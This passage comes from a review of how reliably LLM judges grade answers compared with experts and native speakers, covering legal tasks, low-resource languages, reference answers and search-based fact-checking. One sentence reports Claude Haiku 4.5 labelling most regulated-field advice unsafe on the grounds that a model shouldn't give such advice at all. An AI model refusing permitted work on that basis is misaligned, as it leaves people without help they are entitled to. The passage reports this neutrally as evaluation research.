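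An answer key can also be wrong, as some of the MT-Bench references were, so an answer that a judge seems to over-credit may be right. A few such mistakes can badly distort an estimate of a judge's error rate. Suppose a model answers 49 of 50 questions correctly, but the experts' solutions to three of those 49 are wrong. Four answers then count as wrong under the key, though three of them are correct. A perfect judge would accept those three and reject the fourth, which gives it a false acceptance rate of 75% when measured against the key. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so the measured rate increasingly reflects faults in the key.

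Experts can find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but they can't calculate how much detail to give a person with anxiety, or whether to deduct one mark or seven for a missing section number. In fields that depend on such judgments, researchers can reduce the error in the human standard only by using more experts and reporting how much those experts disagree.

### What makes a specialist judge generous or strict?

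All three LLM judges in the legal studies had a reference answer, so having one doesn't by itself determine whether a judge grades more generously or more harshly than experts. The choice of model doesn't determine this by itself either, since GPT-4o was the judge in both the Polish and the Korean study.

The quality of the answers explains little of the difference. In the two-number model, the Korean verdicts imply a k of about 0.82 and a g, the chance of accepting an answer that the judge cannot check, of about 0.18. Such a judge gives too high an overall score only if fewer than 18% of the answers are correct, and even at 10% the score would be only 1.4 points too high. The Polish drafts were very poor, but that alone would not make such a judge more than 50 points too generous.

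The form of the task is a more likely cause. In the Korean study, the judge had to decide whether a short answer matched an official reply. GPT-4o had a similar task in *No Free Labels*, where it graded answers to finance questions well when given a reference. In the Polish study, the judge had to score a long document, most of which the answer list did not cover. The prompt did not specify how many of the 30 points for use of law to deduct for a non-existent article. Researchers could easily test this explanation by having GPT-4o check the three Polish drafts against the answer list, one item at a time, and report each article it could not confirm. If the scores stayed high, ignorance of Polish law would be the better explanation.

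References at least protect against polished prose on the wrong subject. To test their three judges, Zubaer and colleagues submitted model solutions written for other cases. These were expert legal writing that cited real statutes, but they scored 0 out of 100, while the correct solutions scored 100. The Polish drafts were harder to catch because they applied the wrong law to the right case.

Detailed marking rules can also lower a judge's scores. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed the Thai rules from the prompt, GPT-5.4 Pro's average score rose by 0.87 points out of 10. But rules don't help every judge. In *GREEKBARBENCH*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) had lawyers highlight the passages that mattered in the model answers to Greek bar exam questions. With these highlights, five of seven judges agreed more closely with two licensed lawyers on how to rank models, and two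 agreed less. Agreement for the weakest judge, GPT-4.1 nano, fell from 0.54 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. This measure depends only on the differences between models, so adding two points to every answer would not change a judge's result.

Without a reference, a judge's strictness may depend on how it interprets the criterion. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether AI-written advice in regulated fields such as finance was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. No experts graded the advice, so it is unclear which judges were right.

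On this evidence, an LLM judge grading specialist answers is most likely to be too generous when it gives partial credit to long answers, the errors fall outside its reference, and the experts it is compared with are strict. It is most likely to be too harsh when it gives all-or-nothing verdicts on short answers, treats a brief reference as complete, and is compared with lay graders who accept loose matches. A developer who has found a judge to be strict on short legal questions therefore has little reason to expect it to be strict on a 20-page legal opinion.

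## Do judges score answers in low-resource languages too high?

LLM judges often score answers in low-resource languages higher than native speakers do, but not always. In comparisons from 2026, they scored answers about Igbo customs far too high, scored most tutoring answers in ten African languages too low, and were nearly accurate when they only had to compare a text with a reference in Akan or Amharic. Igbo is low-resource even though it has about 30 million speakers, because models learn mostly from text in English and a few other languages.

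### Top marks by default

An early sign that LLM judges score too high came from languages with plenty of training text. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's grades with human grades on about 7,400 texts that a GPT-4 application had written in English and eight other languages. Three people graded each text, giving more than 20,000 human judgments. Both the people and GPT-4 used a scale of 0 to 2 to score how natural each text sounded, how good its content was and how well it followed instructions. They also checked for hallucinations and harmful content.

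The table gives kappa alongside the F1 score, which also has a maximum of 1 but makes no allowance for chance.

| Language | F1, among people | F1, people and GPT-4 | Kappa, among people | Kappa, people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
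| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Czech | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

GPT-4's F1 score fell furthest behind in Japanese, Czech and Chinese. Its kappa was low in every language and almost zero in Japanese and Chinese. A judge that gives nearly every text top marks would produce this combination. If people give 85% of texts a 2 and the judge gives all of them a 2, they agree 85% of the time, but kappa is 0.

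The scores fit this explanation. GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, including many where people gave less or disagreed. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, people disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave those a 0 or a 1. Three people who disagree on a scale that ends at 2 must average below 2, so GPT-4 scored nearly all of these texts above the human average. The difference may often have been small, since two 2s and a 1 average 1.67.

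GPT-4 nearly matched people's F1 on summaries (0.93, against 0.94 among people) but fell further behind on documents written from a short prompt (0.84 against 0.91) and on text that filled a gap between passages (0.88 against 0.94). Among the criteria, the gap was widest for following instructions (0.76 against 0.88), followed by content quality (0.80 against 0.86), natural-sounding language (0.89 against 0.92) and hallucinations (0.96 against 0.98).

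None of these languages is low-resource, so the study can only suggest what might happen in Igbo or Nepali. Most of the texts were also good, so Hada and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the agreement came from GPT-4's tendency to give high scores. *METAL* (2024), a follow-up, addressed this by having GPT-4 write 1,000 summaries of deliberately varied quality in ten languages. Of the LLM judges, GPT-4 with detailed instructions came closest to native speakers' scores, but the judges often gave incorrect reasons for their scores.

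### Confident errors in Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language, half of them about local culture. One was why, in Telugu tradition, a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. Between 12 and 20 models answered the questions in each language. Three native speakers and GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers and scored answers one at a time. The table shows their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several graders.

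| Format and type of question | Among people | People and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise, other | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct scoring, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Direct scoring, other | 0.49 | 0.37 |

In direct scoring, native speakers agreed with one another almost as well on cultural questions as on the rest, but GPT-4's agreement with them was only 0.24 on cultural questions, compared with 0.37 on the others. GPT-4 therefore probably lacked knowledge that the native speakers had or could find. They searched online to check for hallucinations, while GPT-4 had only the question and the answer.

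When GPT-4 erred, it tended to score answers too high. It missed hallucinations that people caught, and it gave higher scores than people did for both language and task quality. When people had marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Some of those choices may have been sensible, but Watts and colleagues read some of the cases and found that confident hallucinations misled GPT-4 more easily than they misled people. Kranti and Vajjala's three-language study also found that judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers.

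In direct scoring, GPT-4 agreed with humans least in Bengali and Odia. When Watts and colleagues ranked the models by average score, GPT-4's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.43 in Bengali and 0.53 in Odia, but 0.91 in Telugu. A shortage of text can't fully explain this order, because Bengali has more text online than Telugu. Each language also had its own 20 questions, and some sets may have been harder to grade.

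### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

Researchers also test whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on five kinds of task in 25 languages. They treated each judge's verdicts in different languages as if they came from separate graders, and found an average agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of about 0.3. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

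These results can't show whether judges score answers too high, because every answer in the study was correct. Fu and Liu used only correct answers because it is hard to produce wrong ones that match exactly across many languages. The only error a judge could make was to reject a correct answer or mark it down, so a judge that accepted everything would have made no errors.

The kappa values also make the judges look less consistent than they were. On reading-comprehension questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would match 95.4% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 means they matched about 96.1% of the time.

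*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports accuracy as well as consistency because a judge can make the same mistake in every language. Similarly, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that different judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people. It draws on 42 judges and about 87,600 human labels in eight Indian languages.

### Comparisons from 2026

Of these comparisons, the one on Igbo culture shows the largest proportional inflation in scores. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about customs, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. They asked each question in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two. A native-speaking linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash then graded 1,238 answers from the other seven models on scales from 0 to 2. They gave the same score for language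 quality 90.9% of the time (kappa 0.83), but kappa was only 0.11 for truth to Igbo culture. The linguist's average score for cultural truth was 0.054, and Gemini's was 0.574.

Gemini thus awarded about 29% of the available marks for cultural truth, compared with the linguist's 3%. When nearly every answer is wrong, a judge can produce such a gap without accepting an unusually large share of the answers it can't check. When Gemini answered the questions itself, the linguist rated 26% of its answers fully correct. In the two-number model, if Gemini also has the relevant fact 26% of the time when judging (k), it only needs to accept 38% of the answers it can't check (g) to give a score of 29%. Most of the judges examined earlier had a higher g.

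However, a single linguist did all the human grading and may have been very strict. GPT-4o mini chose the right option in 87.0% of multiple-choice questions, yet the linguist rated only 2.3% of its written explanations fully correct. Multiple choice is easier, but the gap is still large. The close agreement on language quality may also make Gemini look like a better judge than it is, because some small models produced gibberish in Igbo that almost any grader would notice.

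In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 members of five African communities graded 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, scoring each from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted their community's life. Five LLM judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the members' average was 24.5, and the judges gave 35 to 45 points more. For the Kikuyu in Kenya, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 gave 14 to 16 points less than the members did. Lowering all of GPT-5.5's scores to correct the Xichangana error would therefore move its Kikuyu scores further from the members' scores.

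The participants objected to details that an outsider could easily miss. One story for the amaXhosa of South Africa described umxhentso, a traditional dance, as a food. A Mozambican participant pointed out that wearing a hat to a medical consultation is disrespectful. These scores measure more than factual accuracy, because participants also marked down stories so generic that they could have come from anywhere.

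Other comparisons found no general tendency for judges to score too high. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages gave tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did on most criteria. The gaps were widest for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. *WAXAL* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro score how well a model's output preserved the meaning of a reference text. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini's scores averaged 0.01 above native speakers' scores in Akan and 0.05 above them in Amharic. The task required Gemini to understand both languages but not to know any local facts.

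In Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, LLM judges scored weak models too high and strong ones too low. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports that native speakers' average scores for the models ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, and the judges' from only 1.89 to 2.89. The judges must therefore have scored the weakest model at least 0.73 points too high and the strongest at least 0.93 too low. For correct use of Bashkir, they ranked the old GPT-2 above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers ranked them the other way round.

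LLM judges seem to be more reliable when they assign simple labels than when they score quality. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to label whether models had refused requests in five Indian languages. Native speakers who reviewed the labels agreed with almost all of them, except in Telugu, where they rejected 68 of 320. In all 68, Gemma had labelled an answer a refusal when the reviewer thought the model had complied. The reviewers could see Gemma's label while deciding, which may have raised agreement.

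### Language, local knowledge or familiar text?

An LLM judge might score an Igbo answer too high because it processes Igbo poorly, because it lacks information about Igbo customs, or because the answer resembles the judge's own writing. To separate these causes, an experiment has to change one and keep the other two fixed.

In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) came close to isolating the effect of language. They put the same 500 questions and answers into six languages and gave the judges a reference answer in English. GPT-4o had written each answer to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and people had checked the results. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the intended scores almost as well in Bengali (a kappa of 0.64) and Telugu (0.61) as in German (0.66). Llama 3.1 405B's agreement fell further, from 0.66 in German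 to 0.51 in Telugu. When the judges' scores were wrong, they were too high on average.

Those answers may have been unusually easy for GPT-4o to read, because it had translated them itself before people corrected the translations. On new answers from other models, its scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.61 in Hindi but only 0.37 in Bengali. The native speakers agreed with one another equally well in both languages, so their disagreements don't explain the difference. GPT-4o may have struggled with the less polished Bengali that models actually write.

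Hada and colleagues shuffled 10% of the words in each text to test how GPT-4 judges command of language. GPT-4 never lowered its naturalness score for shuffled documents written from a Chinese or Japanese prompt. The researchers suggest that flexible word order in these languages might explain this. Both languages are also written without spaces, so a program that split words at spaces would have changed very little.

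There is stronger evidence that local knowledge matters. The stories that Ochieng and colleagues tested were in English or Portuguese, so the judges' errors can't have come from poor command of an African language. Knowledge of regional Portuguese may still have mattered, as one Mozambican participant complained that the stories sounded Brazilian. In the Igbo study, Gemini agreed closely with the linguist about language but disagreed about culture. Uzor and colleagues could test this explanation further by comparing the two graders' cultural scores for English answers and for Igbo answers. If Gemini overrated the English answers just as much, poor command of Igbo could not be the cause.

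Self-preference has also affected some results. When GPT-4 replaced people as the judge in the Indian study, its own average ranking rose by 1.4 places, the largest rise among 11 models. Hada and colleagues had GPT-4 grade only text from a GPT-4 application, so their study can't separate self-preference from a general tendency to score too high. In the Igbo study, Gemini didn't grade its own answers, but it might still have favoured text similar to them.

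Lack of local knowledge is thus the best-supported explanation for the inflated cultural scores, but none of these studies varied all three causes. An experiment could do so by giving a judge true and false claims about Igbo customs and about famous world events. Each claim would appear in English and in Igbo, with one version worded by a person and another by the judge. If the judge accepted more false claims about customs than about events in both languages, regardless of who worded them, lack of local knowledge would be the likely cause.

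### Languages where nobody has checked the judge

Some researchers use judges in low-resource languages without testing them there. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, two tested only its consistency, and eight did neither. Three of those eight used judges in low-resource languages. One covered Nepali, another covered Yorùbá, and the third covered 18 languages, including Swahili and Telugu.

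The figure of 23 overstates how much checking was done, because a paper counted even if it tested only one language. The developers of one judge used it on dialogue in five languages but compared its judgments with people's only in English, where its reliability was least in doubt. These gaps matter even more if researchers then use a judge's labels to train automatic metrics for many languages.

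Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages tested in only eight of the survey's 33 papers, and six of those eight focused on South Asia. The only sub-Saharan African languages tested were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá. No paper included an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and neither did any of the 2026 comparisons described above, which came out after the survey's search ended in November 2025. So there is no good basis for saying whether judges score answers in Quechua or Māori too high.

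### Testing a judge with damaged answers

Finding native speakers to grade answers can be slow and expensive. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids the need for them by damaging a good answer. A program cuts off the ending, reorders the sentences, changes numbers, removes names or adds repeated sentences. The judge then compares the original with the damaged version in both orders, and should pick the original each time.

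KC tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B in four languages. The table shows how often the model chose the original, gave the same verdict in both orders, and preferred an answer padded with repetition.

| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
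| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

The judge was clearly worst in Swahili, where it changed its verdict more than half the time when the order changed. KC likens this to flipping a coin, which goes too far, because the judge still chose the original more than 50% of the time. KC also combines the results into a reliability score and reports a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili. The scores are 0.714 and 0.550, so the gap is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score.

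These figures are rough. KC started with only ten answers in each language, so a few unusual answers could have affected the comparison. The damage may also be worse in some languages than in others. The program finds names partly by looking for capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have, so it may have left many names in place.

This method can reveal with little effort that a judge is much less reliable in one language than in another. Like other pairwise tests, it can't show whether the judge scores answers too high. KC could have the judge score each version separately, but people would still need to decide how many marks to deduct for a missing name or a wrong number.

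Most of the damage is also easier to notice than a fluent false claim. Changing a number most resembles the errors that matter for little-known subjects, because a judge that lacks the correct date can't tell which version is right. Separate results for changed numbers and reordered sentences would therefore help show whether a judge struggles in Swahili because it lacks facts or because it has a poor command of the language.

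## Do reference answers, source documents or search correct the judge?

When a judge lacks a fact, a developer can put a correct answer in the prompt, supply the document that the graded answer should agree with, or let the judge search. Each remedy works well when the added material is correct and settles the claim, but for a subject like Anders Tollqvist, most of the effort goes into finding such material.

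### A correct answer in the prompt

Krumdick and colleagues compared references on questions that each judge had answered incorrectly. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human experts (kappa) when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The figures come from the revised version of their paper, so GPT-4o's figure without a reference differs slightly from the one given earlier.

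| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A human-written reference helped every judge a great deal. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped none of them and lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. This is unsurprising, because a model that has failed a question will usually write a wrong reference for it.

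A model can write the reference if a person checks it. The researchers also tried using GPT-4o's answers as references once people had confirmed they were correct. On questions that the judges had failed, these gave a kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.57 for human-written references and 0.22 with no reference. Checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, but a person checking a claim about Tollqvist would still have to find the obituary.

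A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. When the researchers edited references to make them wrong, the judges' overall kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference, and the judges rejected many correct answers.

Other studies also find that references have large effects. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference could accurately grade answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Kranti and Vajjala found that references reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. They recommend testing a judge with references on a sample of answers before relying on it without references.

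Han and colleagues show how a judge can still go wrong when it has the correct answer. They graded the same answers about solar cells under three conditions.

| Judge and material | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with retrieved passages | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
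| Qwen3-14B, question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with retrieved passages | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, with correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with retrieved passages | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with correct answer | 17.0% | 7.3% |

Claude graded almost perfectly when it had the correct answer and a rule for rounding errors. Qwen3-8B still accepted about one wrong answer in six, even though it only had to compare each answer with the correct one.

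A judge can also be too strict when it compares a response with a stored answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) used questions in several languages and counted a response as correct if it meant the same as a stored answer, even in another script. The judge disagreed with the researchers' labels 14 times, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a correct response.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

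A reference helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by changing references. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the usual answer, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, a name from another question. A model then wrote one sentence naming Shere Khan and another naming Bing Russell.

Each judge graded both sentences under the original reference and again under the changed one. The task was to grade against the reference regardless of its content, so under the changed one a judge should accept Bing Russell and reject Shere Khan.

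The researchers ran this test with 13 judges on four sets of questions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the share of sentences GPT-4o graded correctly fell 48.7 points, from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly changed ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell only 2.3 points.

GPT-4o's errors were mostly false rejections. Under the changed references, it rejected 86.0% of the sentences that matched the reference and 85.5% of those that didn't. It seems to have departed from its instructions by being too strict, accepting an answer only if it both matched the reference and was true.

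Ignoring the reference isn't always a fault, either. If a real answer key wrongly named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, a developer might be glad that the judge rejected it. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a milder case, in which its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ignored the reference for a vague question about the boy and girl in *The Cat in the Hat* and accepted an answer that was reasonable under another reading of the question. This was the judge's only error in 30 answers.

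More believable changes caused smaller losses. When GPT-5 supplied plausible wrong answers as the new references, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss under random changes from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge instead of the reference.

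Models trained to reason did much better. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the reasoning version lost 13.8. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, which seems too strong given how well GPT-5 did.

Another of their tests suggests that a judge often grades by a correct reference even when its own answer is wrong. They selected questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference, then used the judge's answer as the changed reference. The judge's accuracy was nearly the same with both, even though the original reference contradicted its answer. The researchers emphasise instead that judges grade well when the reference agrees with them. The accuracy with the original reference fits GPT-4o's recovery on the finance and maths questions it had failed. Some of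 the contradictions were slight, though. For one question, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference had "separationism".

### Do references work best on obscure facts?

Lee and colleagues also varied how famous the new reference was. For questions about people, they took the new name from the 50 most-viewed or the 50 least-viewed people in PopQA, a set of questions about entities. For example, one changed reference said that Dwayne Johnson, not John Hurt, had played the Elephant Man. All the judges lost more accuracy when the new name was famous.

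Popularity in this test refers to Dwayne Johnson, the new reference, not to the film in the question. A judge may have learned enough about him to identify the reference as false. The result therefore doesn't show how judges use references for questions about obscure subjects.

References may work best on obscure facts, because a judge with little information about Tollqvist has little that could contradict a reference about him. Lee and colleagues found that judges followed altered references more readily on facts that change quickly than on permanent ones. Models probably learn fast-changing facts less firmly. But nobody appears to have tested this idea by comparing questions about popular and obscure subjects.

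The same readiness would be harmful when the reference is wrong. A judge could catch the mistake about Dwayne Johnson but would probably accept a reference that gave Tollqvist the wrong birthplace. Judges can also follow other misleading information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges moved towards earlier scores shown in the prompt. Telling the judges to disregard those scores didn't remove the effect.

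A good experiment would give judges both correct and incorrect references for subjects of varying popularity. If judges follow both kinds more closely as subjects become rarer, references will help most on obscure facts, but developers will also need to check those references most carefully.

### The document behind the answer

When an answer is supposed to agree with a particular document, such as an article that a chatbot has summarised, the judge can check the answer against that document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by three researchers at the company Hosho, gives an example in which a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that the three passages it had been given didn't contain enough information. A judge given only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price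 of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The researchers repeated this comparison on 1,100 claims that people had marked as supported or unsupported by a document. They tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but using it instead of Gemini made far less difference than supplying the document.

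Part of this gain comes from how the test is labeled. The labels record whether a document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so even a judge with perfect knowledge could mislabel some claims without the document.

The judge still made many errors when it had the document. It wrongly flagged 15% of supported claims, down from 43% without the document. Combined with the balanced accuracies, these figures imply that it accepted about 26% to 30% of unsupported claims with the document, down from about 40% to 44% without it.

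Judges without the source were not always generous, either. On the 500 pairs of answers described earlier, the judge without the relevant knowledge flagged 54% of the correct answers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645, so it must have flagged about 83% of the wrong ones. In the two-number model, its g was only about 0.24. Its prompt listed types of error to look for, which may explain why it was much stricter than judges that only have to say whether an answer is correct.

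The judge did better on these pairs when it couldn't see the question. It flagged only 20% of the correct answers, and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to recall an answer and penalise anything different. They couldn't isolate this cause because the two prompts also differed in wording. If they are right, a judge that recalls a wrong answer about an obscure subject could penalise correct ones.

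### A reference is not a substitute for a source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested giving the judge a reference answer, either in place of the source document or alongside it, on sentences from news summaries and on questions with a single correct answer. The table gives Gemini's balanced accuracy.

| Material given to the judge | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
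| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The reference worked even better than the source on single-answer questions. On news summaries, the reference summary alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it also had the reference summary.

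The likely reason is that an article has many acceptable summaries. The reference summary may leave out a true sentence because its writer chose to include something else, and the judge then treats the sentence as unsupported. A short reference biography of Tollqvist could cause the same error. It would help a judge grade an answer about his birthplace, but might lead the judge to reject true details about his career in a longer answer.

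Better instructions might prevent some of this damage. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that references bring only modest gains on open-ended tasks when the prompt doesn't explain how to use them. Its prompt tells the judge to compare the candidates with the reference for quality and content while still considering the original instruction. Nobody appears to have tried that prompt on the news summaries.

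The source also has to be the right one. When the Hosho researchers gave the judge a document that belonged to a different question, it found 76% of the real errors, up from 61% with no document, but its false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. With the right document, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. The wrong document seems to have made the judge flag more material, both correct and incorrect.

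The amount of text the judge receives matters less. When the judge saw only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source on average, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors but raised slightly more false alarms. Hiding the right document among ten irrelevant ones lowered the share of errors found by at most five percentage points. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint takes almost no extra work and reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

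Relevant passages can still lack the decisive fact. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 saw at most eight passages when judging, too few to check most medians, and the retrieved papers barely helped it, as the earlier table shows. In the two-number model, its k stayed at 0.58 while its g fell from 0.27 to 0.21, so the passages made it slightly stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The overall score it gave, 20.8%, was still close to the true 20.4% because its false acceptances and false rejections almost cancelled out.

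### Searching for each claim

When a developer has neither a reference nor a source, a judge can search for evidence. Fact-checking systems usually divide a long answer into separate claims so that they don't overlook one false detail among several correct ones. The answer about Tollqvist would become claims about his birthplace, his year of birth, his degree, the bridge and its opening date. For each claim, the system writes a query, retrieves passages and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither.

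*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes several fact-checking systems. InFact works through six fixed stages, from interpreting the claim to justifying the verdict. FIRE decides after each search whether to give a verdict or search again. FIRE's developers found that small models often repeat almost the same query, and that forcing them to search more raises costs without improving accuracy.

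Pavlíček and colleagues separated judging from searching by giving ten judges the same passages for 293 claims. Of these, 193 came from two sets based on Wikipedia and 100 were claims people made in the real world. The judges ranged in size from 9 to 122 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model.

Even with identical evidence, the judges' accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on the first Wikipedia set, 60% to 80% on the second and 48% to 72% on the real-world claims. About two-thirds of the real-world claims were false, and only two judges beat the 66% they would have scored by calling every claim false.

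Of 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, the systems left between 17 and 82 unsettled, depending on the judge. Most of these undecided verdicts came from the judges themselves, and the rest from a program that overruled verdicts it classed as poorly justified. Larger models didn't leave fewer claims unsettled. But the researchers hadn't checked whether every set of passages contained enough evidence, so some of the undecided verdicts may have been reasonable.

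The researchers did trace the evidence in a separate run with the 9-billion-parameter judge. The system left unsettled 34 claims that annotators had decided, although the judge had all the annotators' evidence for 33 of them. For one claim, the passages showed that it began on a satirical website, but the judge said they didn't address the event itself. For another, the judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but gave the verdict "supported". The checking program detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

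These systems became much less accurate when they had to find the evidence themselves. Searching once before giving a verdict produced correct verdicts on 81% and 74% of the claims in the two Wikipedia sets when the search covered only small collections of evidence chosen by annotators. Accuracy fell to 62% and 57% when the search covered all of Wikipedia. On real-world claims, accuracy fell from 65% to 36% when archived web pages replaced the annotators' notes.

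The system's errors when searching Wikipedia are especially relevant to obscure subjects. Annotators had marked 65 of the claims as lacking enough evidence. The system agreed on 49 of them when it searched the small collections, but on only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. Of its 51 errors with Wikipedia, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

The small collections contained nothing on the subjects of 39 of these claims, and the system got 38 right. For the other 26, the collections contained evidence about a related claim, and the system got only 11 right. The judge could recognise that it had no evidence when the passages were irrelevant, but often failed to when the passages were close to the subject. The researchers didn't check whether the confident verdicts had any basis, and Wikipedia may settle some claims that the annotators had left open.

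More searching did not improve accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues also used another 714 Wikipedia claims to test an agent that chose its own searches. The agent made about nine model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search. It was 1.5 points less accurate than the single search, well within the margin of error. The agent used the same small model as the main test, so a leading model might search more effectively.

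### When good sources are scarce

A search for Tollqvist will probably find pages about Växjö, Chalmers and Swedish railways, and perhaps about another person with the same surname. None of these pages shows who designed the Hällby bridge, but they resemble the related evidence that led to so many confident verdicts on Wikipedia claims. The source that would settle the question may be a newspaper that nobody has put online.

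Real-world claims have the same problem. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, 99 claims cited web pages, but the archive contained all of the cited pages for only 39 of them. The system retrieved every cited page for nine claims, and because it limited the amount of text, the judge saw every cited page for only six.

Sources about a little-known subject can also disagree. For example, they give two dates for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints. Extra passages would help the judge only if they included both dates or explained which was right. A person would face the same difficulty, but could check where each date came from or write to an archive.

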